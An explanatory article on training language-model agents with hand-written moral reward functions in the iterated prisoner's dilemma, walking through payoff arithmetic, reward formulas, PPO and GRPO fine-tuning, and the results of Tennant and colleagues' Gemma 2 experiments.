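# Intrinsic Moral Rewards for Fine-Tuning Language-Model Agents

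## Social dilemmas and reinforcement fine-tuning

An intrinsic moral reward is a training signal that a program computes from a stated moral rule. Researchers use such rewards to fine-tune language-model agents, which choose actions as well as write text. The agent plays a simple game many times, and a short formula scores each move, for example by the total payoff of all players or by whether the agent has just betrayed a partner who cooperated. Training then makes high-scoring moves more likely. The more common way to teach a language model values starts from people's ratings of its replies, which leaves the values implicit in many separate judgments. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, argue that a written rule is easier to interpret and control. They also concede that the method needs a clear numerical payoff, which games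 have but open-ended tasks seldom do.

It is unclear how much agents learn from this training. An agent that cooperates in the game it was trained on may have learned something general about other players' interests, or it may have learned only to output one particular word. Few experiments address this question, and most of them use small models.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. The best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this form at the Rand Corporation, which was studying game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker added the name and the story about prison sentences to explain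 the idea to an audience of psychologists.

Experiments with learning agents drop the prisoners and keep the payoffs. Two players choose at the same moment, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, the main fine-tuning experiment on the subject, used these points, with the agent's own given first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
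|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns the agent 4 points instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. An agent that wants only points will therefore defect whatever it expects the opponent to do. In both cases, defecting instead of cooperating lowers the opponent's score by 3, so the pair loses 2 points in total. Two selfish agents end up with 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

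Tennant and colleagues distinguish two motives for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Players have a motive of greed, because exploiting a cooperator brings the highest payoff, and of fear, because cooperating with a defector brings the lowest. Two related games each involve only one of these motives. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation brings the highest payoff, so players defect only out of fear that their partner will. In the volunteer's dilemma, also known as chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so they defect only out of greed.

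### What repetition changes

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly, and each can base its choices on the other's earlier moves. Robert Axelrod twice invited anyone to submit strategies to a round-robin tournament of this game. Tit-for-tat won both times, according to *Background to Axelrod's Tournament* in the Axelrod documentation. The strategy starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move, so it never defects first and returns to cooperating after a single cooperative move by the opponent.

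An agent that always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns 3 points a round. An agent that always defects earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every round after that, because tit-for-tat responds to each defection by defecting in the next round. Over *n* rounds the totals are 3*n* and *n* + 3, so always defecting earns more only if the game lasts one round. An agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 4 and 0 in turn, an average of 2 points a round.

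Learning algorithms usually discount later points, multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each round of delay. This can bring back the temptation to defect. Against tit-for-tat, defecting once and then returning to cooperation earns 4 and then 0, while cooperating in both rounds earns 3 and then 3. Cooperation is better when 3 + 3γ > 4, or γ > 1/3. Training that credits each move only with the points from its own round is equivalent to setting γ to zero, so defecting always earns one point more than cooperating, even against tit-for-tat.

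### How a reward changes a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first train it to predict large amounts of text, then adjust it in a stage that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls post-training. This stage can include imitating example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can verify. Fine-tuning on a game most resembles the last, because a program can read the move and calculate the score.

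In each training cycle, the model receives a description of the game and an instruction to answer with one of two action words. It samples its reply from its own probabilities, so the same prompt may produce cooperation one time and defection the next. A program computes the reward from the model's action and the opponent's move. An update then adjusts the model's weights slightly, making well-rewarded replies more probable and badly rewarded ones less so. The model is never given a correct answer. Over many cycles, its policy (the mapping from prompts to action probabilities) shifts toward actions that earn higher rewards.

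Accounts of these experiments often refer to PPO (proximal policy optimization). This method compares each reply's reward with the reward predicted by a second trained component, the value function, and limits how far any single update can move the policy. PPO was the dominant method in early large-scale training on human feedback, but the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that repeated sampling and the value function add to the computation it requires.

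*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the average reward of a group of sampled replies as the baseline instead of a value function. A reply's advantage is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. *OR Else* (2026) adds that the quality of this advantage estimate depends on the size of the group and the variety of its rewards.

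LoRA adapters are small matrices added alongside a network's own weight matrices. Fine-tuning trains only the adapters and leaves the original weights frozen. Tennant and colleagues used adapters of rank 64, a measure of the matrices' size, and so trained about 5% of the parameters.

With GRPO, changing the reward can reverse what a model learns from the same replies. For example, if the opponent cooperates, the model might produce six replies that cooperate and two that defect. When the reward is the agent's own payoff, the cooperative replies score 3 and the defections score 4. The mean is 3.25, so each defection is 0.75 above it and becomes more likely. When the reward is the sum of both players' payoffs, the cooperative replies score 6 and the defections score 4. The mean is then 5.5, so each defection is 1.5 below it and becomes less likely. If all eight replies had been identical, each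 would have scored exactly the mean, and the model would have learned nothing from either reward.

A reward on its own leaves the model free to drift. A network under pressure to raise one number can lose its fluency or shrink its output to a few profitable strings, so the training objective usually subtracts a penalty for distance from the original model:

maximize  E[*r*] − β · KL(π, ρ)

Here *r* is the reward, E its expected value, π the policy in training, ρ the original model, and β the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. If the original model chose each of the two actions half the time and the tuned model cooperates 99% of the time, the divergence on that choice is about 0.64.

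The recipe goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where the penalty preserved some variety in the output, encouraged coherent text, and kept the model within the range where a reward model trained on human labels was reliable. The last purpose does not apply in a game with exact payoffs, but the model can still collapse, and *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) credits the penalty with preventing this. A heavy penalty also preserves any leaning the original model had toward one action, so experiments with the same reward but different values of β can produce different policies.

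### Rewards from the game and rewards from a rule

This procedure leaves the choice of reward open. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is the agent's own payoff from the table, called the game reward. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own values or principles. Tennant and colleagues explain the difference using a job, where pay is an extrinsic reward and intellectual enjoyment is an intrinsic one.

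The analogy can mislead because, for software, "intrinsic" means only that the score comes from a formula the researcher writes rather than from the game. It does not imply inner satisfaction. The formula may still use the game's payoffs, for example by adding both players' points together, or it may ignore them and depend only on the moves. Before intrinsic rewards were put to moral uses, researchers had rewarded agents for visiting unfamiliar states, as a stand-in for curiosity.

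### Moral rewards before language models

Early work on cooperation used small agents without language. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) designed a strategy similar to tit-for-tat. Their agents begin by cooperating, try to avoid being exploited, and try to return to mutual cooperation afterwards. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) instead changed the reward and let the agents learn their own strategies.

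Hughes and colleagues, then at DeepMind, borrowed a model of fairness from behavioral economics. They penalized an agent for earning less than the others, which they likened to envy, and for earning more, which they likened to guilt. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a guilt penalty of more than a quarter of the gap between the players' scores reduces the 4 points for exploiting a cooperator to less than the 3 points for cooperating. Guilt doesn't change the scores against a defector, where defecting still earns 1 point and cooperating earns 0. Guilt can therefore sustain cooperation when both agents have the penalty, but it gives an agent no reason to cooperate while the other defects.

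Hughes and colleagues used games more complex than a two-by-two table. Five agents moved around a grid collecting apples, and each could fine another, losing 1 point itself while the target lost 50. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clear waste from the water supply. Selfish learners did badly in this game, while groups of five guilty agents found solutions in which two of them cleaned steadily. In Harvest, apples never grow back in an area that the agents have stripped bare. Guilt helped only slightly here, but a single envious agent could keep the harvest sustainable by fining the others, although the fines consumed a huge amount of what the group gathered. The intrinsic reward stopped helping when it was delayed, so much of its value seems to come from penalizing a harmful act immediately, long before the apples run out. Hughes and colleagues also described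 their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", because cooperation through guilt required a whole population of guilty agents.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a wider range of moral rules and had the resulting agents play each other. One of the six agent types was selfish. The other five were rewarded, respectively, for total welfare, for obeying a norm against betraying a cooperator, for equal payoffs, for kindness (a bonus for every cooperative move), and for a mixture of equality and kindness. The agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward for each action in each situation. They considered only the last pair of moves, so each agent learned just eight estimates. Each pair played 10,000 rounds in each of 100 runs. Their prisoner's dilemma was milder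 than the later one, with 2 points each for mutual defection and 1 for a cooperator who meets a defector.

The selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. The welfare, norm, kindness and mixed agents cooperated with every opponent, including the selfish agent, which exploited them in 100% of runs. It is a little surprising that the norm agent kept cooperating with a constant defector. The norm agent is penalized only for defecting against an opponent who has just cooperated, so it could have retaliated without penalty.

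The equality agents seemed warier because they had not finished learning. They defected against the selfish agent in every run, ended in mutual defection with each other in half of the runs, and exploited the remaining moral agents in 15 to 20% of runs. In the appendix to *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, equality agents trained for 50,000 rounds became fully cooperative too. The game's payoffs mattered as well as the agents' rewards. In the stag hunt, where greed gives no reason to defect, even the selfish agent reached mutual cooperation with the other four moral types in more than 55% of runs.

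The tit-for-tat arithmetic shows which policy earns the most reward, but the same appendix includes a case where training did not find that policy. The learners had a discount factor of 0.9, at which steady cooperation with tit-for-tat is worth 30 points in their version of the game and steady defection is worth 22. The selfish agent still learned to defect against tit-for-tat.

A follow-up, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), moved from pairs to mixed populations in which agents choose their partners. All these agents began with no knowledge beyond their game. A table of eight numbers has no entry for a reworded prompt or a moral question in plain English, so researchers could not test whether cooperation would carry over to either until they applied the same kinds of reward to language models.

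## Moral rules written as reward functions

For their language-model experiment, Tennant and colleagues wrote four reward functions for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In the table, *x* is the number of points the agent earns in a round and *y* is the number its opponent earns.

| Reward | Value for a legal move |
|---|---|
| **Game** | *x* |
| **Utilitarian** | *x* + *y* |
| **Deontological** | −3 if the agent defects and the opponent cooperated in the previous round; otherwise 0 |
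| **Combined** | *x* − 3 if the agent defects and the opponent cooperated in the previous round; otherwise *x* |

An illegal answer, meaning anything other than one of the two action words, scores −6 under all four reward functions. No legal move scores below −3, so an illegal answer is always the worst option. Tennant and colleagues could have prevented illegal answers by suppressing every word except those two in the model's output, but they were concerned that this might hide undesirable behavior. They tried penalties of 15 and 100 before choosing the settings that gave the most stable training.

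The prompt was the same for all four rewards and asked the model which action it would take to achieve the highest possible score in points. The moral rule therefore appeared only in the reward, and the utilitarian reward trained the model to do something other than what the prompt literally asked, at least within a single round.

### The best move in a single round

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) states two rules that generate the whole payoff table: a player who defects gains 1 point, and a player who cooperates gives the opponent 3. An agent that switches from defection to cooperation therefore forgoes 1 point and gives the opponent 3, whatever the opponent does in that round.

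Under the game reward, cooperating always earns 1 point less than defecting. The utilitarian reward also includes the opponent's points, so cooperating earns 2 points more than defecting.

The deontological reward does not depend on the points earned in the game. If the opponent cooperated in the previous round, defecting gets a reward of −3 and cooperating gets 0. If the opponent defected, both moves get 0. A penalty of any other size would rank the moves the same way, but it would change how strongly training discourages defecting against an opponent who has just cooperated.

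In the combined reward, the size of the penalty matters more. After the opponent has cooperated, defecting earns the agent 1 extra point but brings a 3-point penalty, so cooperating is 2 points better. After the opponent has defected, defecting brings no penalty and is 1 point better. The best policy is therefore to copy the opponent's previous move, as tit-for-tat does. With a penalty of ξ points, cooperating after the opponent has cooperated is better by ξ − 1, so the best policy is tit-for-tat when ξ is above 1 and constant defection when it is below 1.

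| Reward | Advantage of cooperating after the opponent cooperated | Advantage of cooperating after the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| **Game** | −1 | −1 |
| **Utilitarian** | +2 | +2 |
| **Deontological** | +3 | 0 |
| **Combined** | +2 | −1 |

The threshold of 1 holds only for these payoffs. Tennant and colleagues also tried scoring the game from 0 to 100. If every payoff were 25 times larger, defecting would gain the agent 25 points, and a penalty of 3 would no longer deter it.

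The zero in the table means that the deontological reward doesn't push the agent toward either action after its opponent defects. Its behavior then depends on something else, such as the original model's tendency to choose one of the two words, or a habit carried over from prompts where cooperation scores better. One agent might learn to forgive defections and another to retaliate, and both would follow the rule perfectly.

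These comparisons count only the reward from the current round. Counting later rounds makes no difference for the deontological reward, because its highest value is 0 and an agent that never breaks the norm always receives it. It can matter for the combined reward. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, an agent that cooperates after a defection loses 1 point now but gains 3 in the next round. If its discount factor is above 1/3, it does better by always cooperating than by copying the opponent's last move.

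Copying has a weakness when both players do it. If one of them cooperated in the last round and the other defected, they swap roles in every later round and average 2 points each instead of 3. If both defected, they never cooperate again. Tennant and colleagues began each training episode with a random previous round, so these situations came up regularly.

### How much the opponent's points must count

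The utilitarian reward gives the opponent's points the same weight as the agent's own. In this game a smaller weight would be enough. Suppose the reward is

*r* = *x* + *w* · *y*

where *w* is the weight on the opponent's points. Cooperating instead of defecting lowers *x* by 1 and raises *y* by 3, so it changes the reward by 3*w* − 1. Cooperation is better when *w* is greater than 1/3. At exactly 1/3 the two moves tie: both score 4 against a cooperator and 4/3 against a defector. The game reward has a weight of 0 and the utilitarian reward a weight of 1, which is three times what cooperation requires.

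More generally, if cooperating lowers the agent's score by *c* points and raises the opponent's by *b*, the weight must exceed *c*/*b*. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tennant and colleagues used for their 2023 agents, cooperating lowers the agent's score by 1 point and raises the opponent's by only 2. The threshold is therefore 1/2, and the utilitarian reward favors cooperation by 1 point instead of 2.

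Game theorists have reached the same threshold in other ways. Willis and colleagues consider players who contract to exchange part of their winnings. If each player keeps a share *s* of its own points and gives the rest to the other, cooperation is the best move for both when *s* is below 3/4. At *s* = 3/4, a player keeps 3/4 of its own points and receives 1/4 of the opponent's, so it in effect weights the opponent's points one third as much as its own.

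*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) instead adds a fraction of the total payoff to each player's own. It defines a game's selfishness level as the smallest fraction at which no player gains by changing strategy alone from an outcome with the highest total. For a prisoner's dilemma with *n* players, this level is *c*/(*b*(*n* − 1) − *c*), or 1/2 here. An agent that adds half the total to its own points has the reward 1.5*x* + 0.5*y*, and the ratio of the weights is again one third. Apt and Schäfer also prove that several earlier models of altruism convert into one another in this way, so they differ mostly in notation.

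The same inequality appears in evolutionary biology as Hamilton's rule, with genetic relatedness in place of the weight. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so the rule predicts they will cooperate if the benefit is more than twice the cost, as *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations* explains. A benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 meet that condition.

The threshold can stay the same when a third player is added. Willis and colleagues extend the game to three players in two ways, either splitting the 3 points from each cooperative move between the other two players or giving them all to one neighbor. If everyone exchanges equal shares, each player must now give away 2/5 of its points instead of 1/4. But each player keeps 3/5 and receives 1/5 of what each of the others earns, so the weight on another player's points relative to its own is still 1/3. In other games, the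 threshold is much higher. Apt and Schäfer find that the tragedy of the commons, in which users exhaust a shared resource, has an infinite selfishness level, so no weight below 1 is sufficient. This is a reason to use the full utilitarian weight when a designer does not know which games an agent will face.

Exchanging points by contract and adding a weight to a training reward lead to the same best move, but they affect the opponent differently. A contract changes the points both players receive, giving each a selfish reason to cooperate, whereas a training reward changes only the agent being trained. If a utilitarian agent cooperates with an opponent that always defects, it earns 0 points a round and the opponent earns 4. The agent's training reward is the combined 4 points, compared with 2 if it also defects, so its optimal policy is to let itself be exploited.

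### Rewards for equality and kindness

The game, utilitarian and deontological rewards had already appeared in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, while the combined reward was new to the language-model experiment. The earlier experiment also used rewards for equality and kindness. The equality reward is

*r* = 1 − |*x* − *y*| / (*x* + *y*)

This reward is 1 when both players earn the same and falls toward 0 as their payoffs move apart. With the payoffs of that experiment, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give a reward of 1, while exploiting the opponent and being exploited both give 0.4. The agent therefore does best to match the opponent's move, cooperating if it thinks the opponent is more likely to cooperate than defect, and defecting otherwise. The other rewards don't require the agent to predict the opponent's move.

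Under the formula, two equality agents earn no more reward for cooperating together than for defecting together. The 2023 agents became cooperative after longer training, but this does not follow from their reward. In the standard runs, they produced less equality than agents trained on the other moral rewards.

The kindness reward gives 5 points for every cooperative move and 0 for every defection. A mixed reward averages the equality score with a kindness score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With equal weights, cooperating scores 0.8 more than defecting when the other player cooperates and 0.2 more when the other player defects. The mixture therefore has the same best move as kindness alone, which fits the finding that mixed agents behaved almost exactly like kindness agents. By the same arithmetic, defecting against a defector becomes the better move once equality has more than 5/8 of the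 weight, but the experimenters observed a more defensive policy only at very high equality weights.

Small changes in how a fairness rule is written can change when an agent should cooperate. In an earlier survey of moral learning in machines, Tennant and colleagues list a reward inspired by John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people should choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. The reward is the lowest payoff that any player receives. In the language-model version of the game, this is 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for one-sided defection. As with the equality reward, the agent should match its opponent, but this reward is higher when both cooperate than when both defect. The agent should therefore cooperate if it thinks there is more than a 1/4 chance that the opponent will, compared with 1/2 under the equality reward.

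### How well the labels fit

The formulas labeled "deontological" and "utilitarian" are much simpler than the ethical theories they are named after. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes its agents as having "very simplified forms of ethical systems". In their survey, Tennant and colleagues respond that the philosophical theories also simplify human life and have still been useful for centuries. This is a fair defense of simplifying, but it doesn't show that these particular formulas keep what matters in the theories.

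Like deontological theories, the deontological reward evaluates the move rather than its result. These theories classify acts as required, permitted or forbidden, and this reward forbids one act and permits all others. It has little else in common with the ethics of Kant, whom the experimenters cite. A simple version of Kant's test is to consider what would happen if everyone acted on the same principle. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone earns 3 points if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, so an agent that applied this test would cooperate even with a partner who had just defected. The reward's norm is closer to what social scientists call conditional cooperation, a term the 2023 experiment also uses for it.

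The one-step memory weakens the norm further. Suppose an agent alternates between defecting and cooperating against tit-for-tat. Its opponent copies each move one round late, so it cooperates when the agent defects and defects when the agent cooperates. Once this pattern is under way, each defection by the agent follows a defection by the opponent, so it incurs no penalty. The agent gets a perfect moral score even though it exploits a cooperator every second round and the pair earns 4 points a round instead of 6. An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat does almost as well, because it is penalized at most twice. Tit-for-tat retaliates in the round after the agent's first defection, and every defection after that round is permissible.

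These loopholes arise because the formula doesn't take into account who defected first or whether the opponent is cooperating now. The agent cannot see the opponent's current move when it chooses its own, but the training program has access to that move, so a different formula could use it. Another difficulty is that, under the combined reward, a large enough payoff would justify breaking the norm, whereas many deontologists hold that at least some duties cannot be traded off in this way.

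The utilitarian reward is closer to its theory, since classical utilitarians recommend maximizing total welfare. It assumes that points measure welfare and that only the two players matter, which is reasonable inside a game. It is harder to know what an agent has learned from this reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the utilitarian and kindness rewards both favor cooperation after every history, so an agent that compares totals will make the same moves as one that always picks the cooperative word. An experimenter can tell them apart only in games where cooperating lowers the total.

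The 2023 experiment also classifies its rewards by where the morality comes from. The deontological norm comes from society, and the virtue of kindness comes from within the agent. This difference has no effect on training, because both formulas just assign points to moves. The distinction between rewards based on outcomes and rewards based on acts is more useful, because it determines what information the training program needs.

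### Stated rules and learned preferences

Tennant and colleagues argue for writing rewards by hand mainly by criticizing the usual alternative, which is to train on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of model outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Tennant and colleagues object that comparisons are expensive to collect, that raters may not represent the people the model will affect, and that human preferences are complex and inconsistent. Because the values stay implicit, a model that seems to have good values may only be imitating its users' morals, and developers might not discover this until after deployment.

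A written reward has no raters, and its content can be inspected. The faults described above may be the strongest evidence for this advantage, because simple arithmetic is enough to find them before anyone trains a model. It shows that alternating defection escapes the deontological penalty and that equality agents can settle into mutual defection. A reward model learned from thousands of comparisons cannot be checked this way. However, a network trained on a written reward is still as hard to read as any other.

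The argument from cost is weaker. *Moral Intrinsic Rewards for Automated Alignment of LLM Agents* describes the method as automated and more cost-effective than current techniques. Scoring a move in a matrix game takes almost no work because the payoffs are already written down, and Tennant and colleagues trained their agents on a single graphics processor. But for a medical decision or a business negotiation, agreeing on a payoff table could take more work than collecting ratings.

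Human feedback also has an advantage that is hard to match with a formula, because people can recognize things they cannot define. In their survey, Tennant and colleagues give the example of toxic language, which developers reduced through human feedback without defining toxicity for every possible sentence. The survey uses Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to illustrate the problems with written rules, which do require definitions. Nobody has managed to define "harm" for every situation a robot might face, and in one story two laws conflict and leave a robot unable to move while its human colleagues are in danger.

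Rewards avoid that deadlock because numbers can be added. The combined reward always ranks the two moves, even when the norm and the agent's interests conflict. But someone has to decide how many points to deduct for breaking a norm, and the result can depend entirely on that number.

The survey places intrinsic moral rewards in the middle of a range of methods. A system in which a logical supervisor removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses is near one end. Constitutional AI is nearer the other. In that method, researchers write principles in ordinary language, and a language model uses them to judge another model's outputs. Those judgments train a reward model, which supplies the reward for fine-tuning. Unlike a payoff formula, the principles can cover almost any subject, but the neural networks that turn them into scores are very hard to interpret. With an intrinsic reward, the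 designer specifies the scoring exactly, and only the policy is learned.

### Who writes the rule, and what it needs

A written reward still depends on human judgment, because someone has to choose the rule. Tennant and colleagues say that who should choose is beyond the scope of their survey, and they treat the values as interchangeable parts that a user of the system could supply. A pool of raters can be unrepresentative, and a single designer is even more so. Publishing the formula lets other people see the choice and dispute it, but doesn't give the designer authority to make it. The same method can also train an agent on a bad rule. Replacing the utilitarian reward with the game reward takes a small change to the code and trains the agent to be selfish.

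A developer can give its own agent an intrinsic reward for cooperating, but Willis and colleagues also worry that independent, self-interested parties may see no reason to do the same. They therefore prefer contracts that redistribute real payoffs. Their objection is weaker when one company trains all the agents and stronger when agents from rival companies interact.

As Tennant and colleagues acknowledge, the utilitarian reward also requires either direct access to both players' payoffs or a reliable estimate of them, while the deontological reward needs only the opponent's previous move. Underestimating the opponent's points has the same effect as reducing their weight, so the one-third threshold shows how accurate the estimate has to be. In this game, a program can underestimate those points by a factor of nearly three without changing the best move, but in the 2023 version a factor of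 two is too much. An opponent that supplied its own figures might have a reason to exaggerate them.

Adding payoffs together assumes that they are in the same unit. Willis and colleagues require a common currency that every player values equally. Points in a game meet this condition because the designer defines them that way, but time, money and health do not, because people in different circumstances value them differently.

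Finally, the designer has to write a specification for each new environment, which Tennant and colleagues name as a limitation. Even in matrix games, the equality reward is undefined when both players receive 0, because it divides by the sum of their payoffs. Mutual defection has this result in the game of chicken that Tennant and colleagues later used as a test. In a conversation, someone would first have to decide which sentences count as defecting. Tennant and colleagues hope that language models will reduce this work by applying a value learned in one environment to others, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

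*Normative alignment*, an invited talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues more generally that negative constraints, or rules that only forbid, often fail for generative models in open-ended environments. It argues that agents need to be able to understand norms, beyond maximizing a generic reward. The deontological reward is a small example of such a constraint. It doesn't require the agent to help anyone, and alternating defection satisfies its literal terms.

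### Combining fixed and learned rewards

In *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) accept much of this criticism. They list simplicity, inflexibility and an inability to adapt to different users as weaknesses of their own method. They propose combining intrinsic rewards with learned reward models during post-training. The fixed rewards would provide a transparent foundation, and the learned models would adjust the agent's behavior to particular users' moral preferences.

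Similar combinations existed before researchers applied moral rewards to language models. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) combined learned rewards with multi-objective reinforcement learning. The method interactively adjusts a single agent to different preferences without computing a separate policy for each. It was tested on a delivery task and an emergency task in which norms conflicted. The 2025 proposal differs in keeping part of the reward fixed.

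The two approaches can also be combined in other ways. In their paper on language-model agents, Tennant and colleagues suggest training one agent on several moral rewards at once, so that it could satisfy people with different values. They also suggest that agents trained on different moral frameworks could serve as judges in a version of Constitutional AI. Each judge would be trained with a fixed formula but could give feedback on outputs that no formula covers.

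The 2025 proposal is a position paper that argues for its approach without testing it. Much would depend on how the two parts of the reward were combined. The simplest design would add them, as the combined reward adds the agent's points to the deontological penalty. The fixed penalty would then deter the agent from breaking the norm only if it were larger than anything the agent could gain by doing so. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff table shows that this gain is 1 point. A learned reward model has no such table, so a designer could not be sure in advance that a given penalty was large enough.

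## What a small language model learned from each reward

To test these reward functions, Tennant and colleagues fine-tuned the two-billion-parameter, instruction-following version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They chose a small model because many agents will probably have to run efficiently on people's own devices. Most of the agents learned the policy that maximized their reward in a single round. The selfish agent's result is puzzling because its opponent played tit-for-tat, so cooperation would have earned it far more over time.

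### The training procedure

In the prompt, the experimenters described a game against another agent, showed the payoffs in a table, and reported both players' moves and points from the previous round. They then asked which action the model would take to get the highest possible score, and told it to answer only "action1" or "action2", which stood for cooperating and defecting. The prompt did not mention cooperation, defection or the prisoner's dilemma, because the experimenters wanted the model to make a decision instead of repeating text from its training data about a famous game.

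Since all the agents received this prompt, any moral behavior that appears during training must come from the reward. A morally trained agent may have acquired a goal that outweighs the instruction, or it may have learned that the question about the score doesn't affect the right answer.

Each run had 1,000 episodes. An episode began with a randomly chosen previous round. The model then played five rounds against tit-for-tat, and each round's moves became the history in the next prompt. After the fifth round, PPO updated the model. The model therefore made 5,000 moves per run, half as many as the tabular agents of 2023. In a second set of runs, the opponent was another language model learning at the same time, and each episode had three rounds, partly to save memory. Tennant and colleagues repeated every experiment with five random seeds and averaged the results.

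The penalty for drifting from the original model started at a strength of 0.2, according to conference slides by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025). The training program also rescaled the rewards using their running average and spread, so multiplying every value in a reward function by ten would have had little effect, but changing one value relative to the others could matter a lot. Early in training, the largest difference was usually between an illegal answer, at −6, and any legal one. Untrained Gemma rarely gave a legal answer, so every agent had to learn the answer format before it could learn much about cooperation from its reward.

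The experimenters also tried letters, digits and random strings as labels. They kept "action1" and "action2" because these gave the most stable training and the most consistent behavior across runs. They then swapped the labels' meanings and trained the selfish agent again. It cooperated slightly more at first but still ended up defecting nearly 100% of the time, so its defection was not just a preference for the label "action2".

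### What each agent learned

| Reward | Best policy for a single round | Behavior learned against tit-for-tat | Difference when two models learned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game** | Always defect | Defected nearly every time | Little |
| **Deontological** | Cooperate after cooperation; make either move after defection | Almost never defected after cooperation, and cooperated more than the norm required | Little |
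| **Utilitarian** | Always cooperate | Reached mutual cooperation | Slightly more defection |
| **Combined** | Copy the opponent's previous move | Cooperated about half the time, and avoided defecting after cooperation | Slightly more defection |

The deontological agent learned its norm quickly. Its general preference for cooperation is harder to explain, because both moves earn a reward of 0 after the opponent has defected. One possible reason is that the prompts are nearly identical apart from the sentence about the previous round, so an update that makes "action1" more likely after cooperation may also make it more likely after defection. The agent also got less practice responding to defection as it learned. If it always cooperates with a tit-for-tat opponent, only one prompt in five, on average, shows that the opponent has just defected, and all of these result from the random starting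 rounds. The preference does not seem to have been very firm, since the deontological agents mostly defected after a defection in later tests with new labels.

The utilitarian agent learned to cooperate more slowly. Tennant and colleagues suggest that this explains the unstable rewards in runs where they switched from the game reward to the utilitarian one. Learning may be slower partly because cooperating with a defector and defecting against a cooperator both give a total of 4 points, so a single reward doesn't show whether the agent made the better move. Training has to separate the effect of the agent's move from the equally large effect of the opponent's. The deontological reward avoids this problem because it depends only on the agent's move and a previous move shown in the prompt.

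The agent trained with the combined reward learned to avoid defecting after its opponent cooperated. The slides by Tennant and colleagues call its behavior "a 50%-50% Cooperate-Defect strategy", and the published paper reports that it cooperated or defected with equal probability across the five runs. These descriptions can be misread as saying that the agent chose at random, but a random agent would defect after half of its opponent's cooperative moves.

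An agent that copies its opponent's previous move also cooperates half the time on average against tit-for-tat, if the four possible starting histories are equally likely. Depending on the starting history, it settles into steady cooperation, steady defection or alternation. Half is the lowest rate possible for an agent that never breaks the norm, because forgiving any defection leads to more cooperation. An average of one half over five runs therefore suggests that all five agents came close to copying, which is the best single-round policy under the combined reward.

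When two models learned together, the utilitarian and combined agents defected slightly more. A changing opponent makes rewards less predictable, which could have slowed their learning. But these agents also trained for only 3,000 moves per run instead of 5,000, and the utilitarian agent was already slow to learn. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Why the selfish agent defected against tit-for-tat

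The policy learned from the game reward earned fewer points against tit-for-tat than the policies learned from the moral rewards. Over a five-round episode with a random starting history, an agent that always defects earns an average of 6.5 points, one that copies its opponent earns 10, and one that always cooperates earns 13.5.

This probably happened because the training program scored each reply only on its own round. The history in the prompt already determines tit-for-tat's move in the current round, so the agent's choice can affect its opponent only in the next one. An agent that has just defected can give up 1 point now to regain 3 points in the next round.

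The agent cannot learn this if each reply is scored separately. The extra 3 points go to the next reply, whether it cooperates or defects, and the earlier cooperation that made them possible gets no credit. PPO's value function removes even the indirect benefit, because its prediction is already higher when the prompt shows that the agent has just cooperated.

The software that Tennant and colleagues used is consistent with this explanation. They trained their agents with version 0.9.4 of Hugging Face's TRL library. *PPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for the slightly earlier version 0.8.6, specifies a single number as the score for each pair of prompt and reply. In a public copy of the trainer's code, this number is added to the reward for the reply's last token, and nothing that happens afterwards counts. The code applies the discount factor to later tokens within the same reply,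 so the documented default of 1 does not make later rounds count.

Researchers could still use this trainer to teach foresight by adding the points from later rounds to each score before giving it to the trainer. The paper's reward definitions don't include that step. Together with the way the trainer ordinarily works, they imply that each score covered only one round, though only the experiment's code could confirm this for certain.

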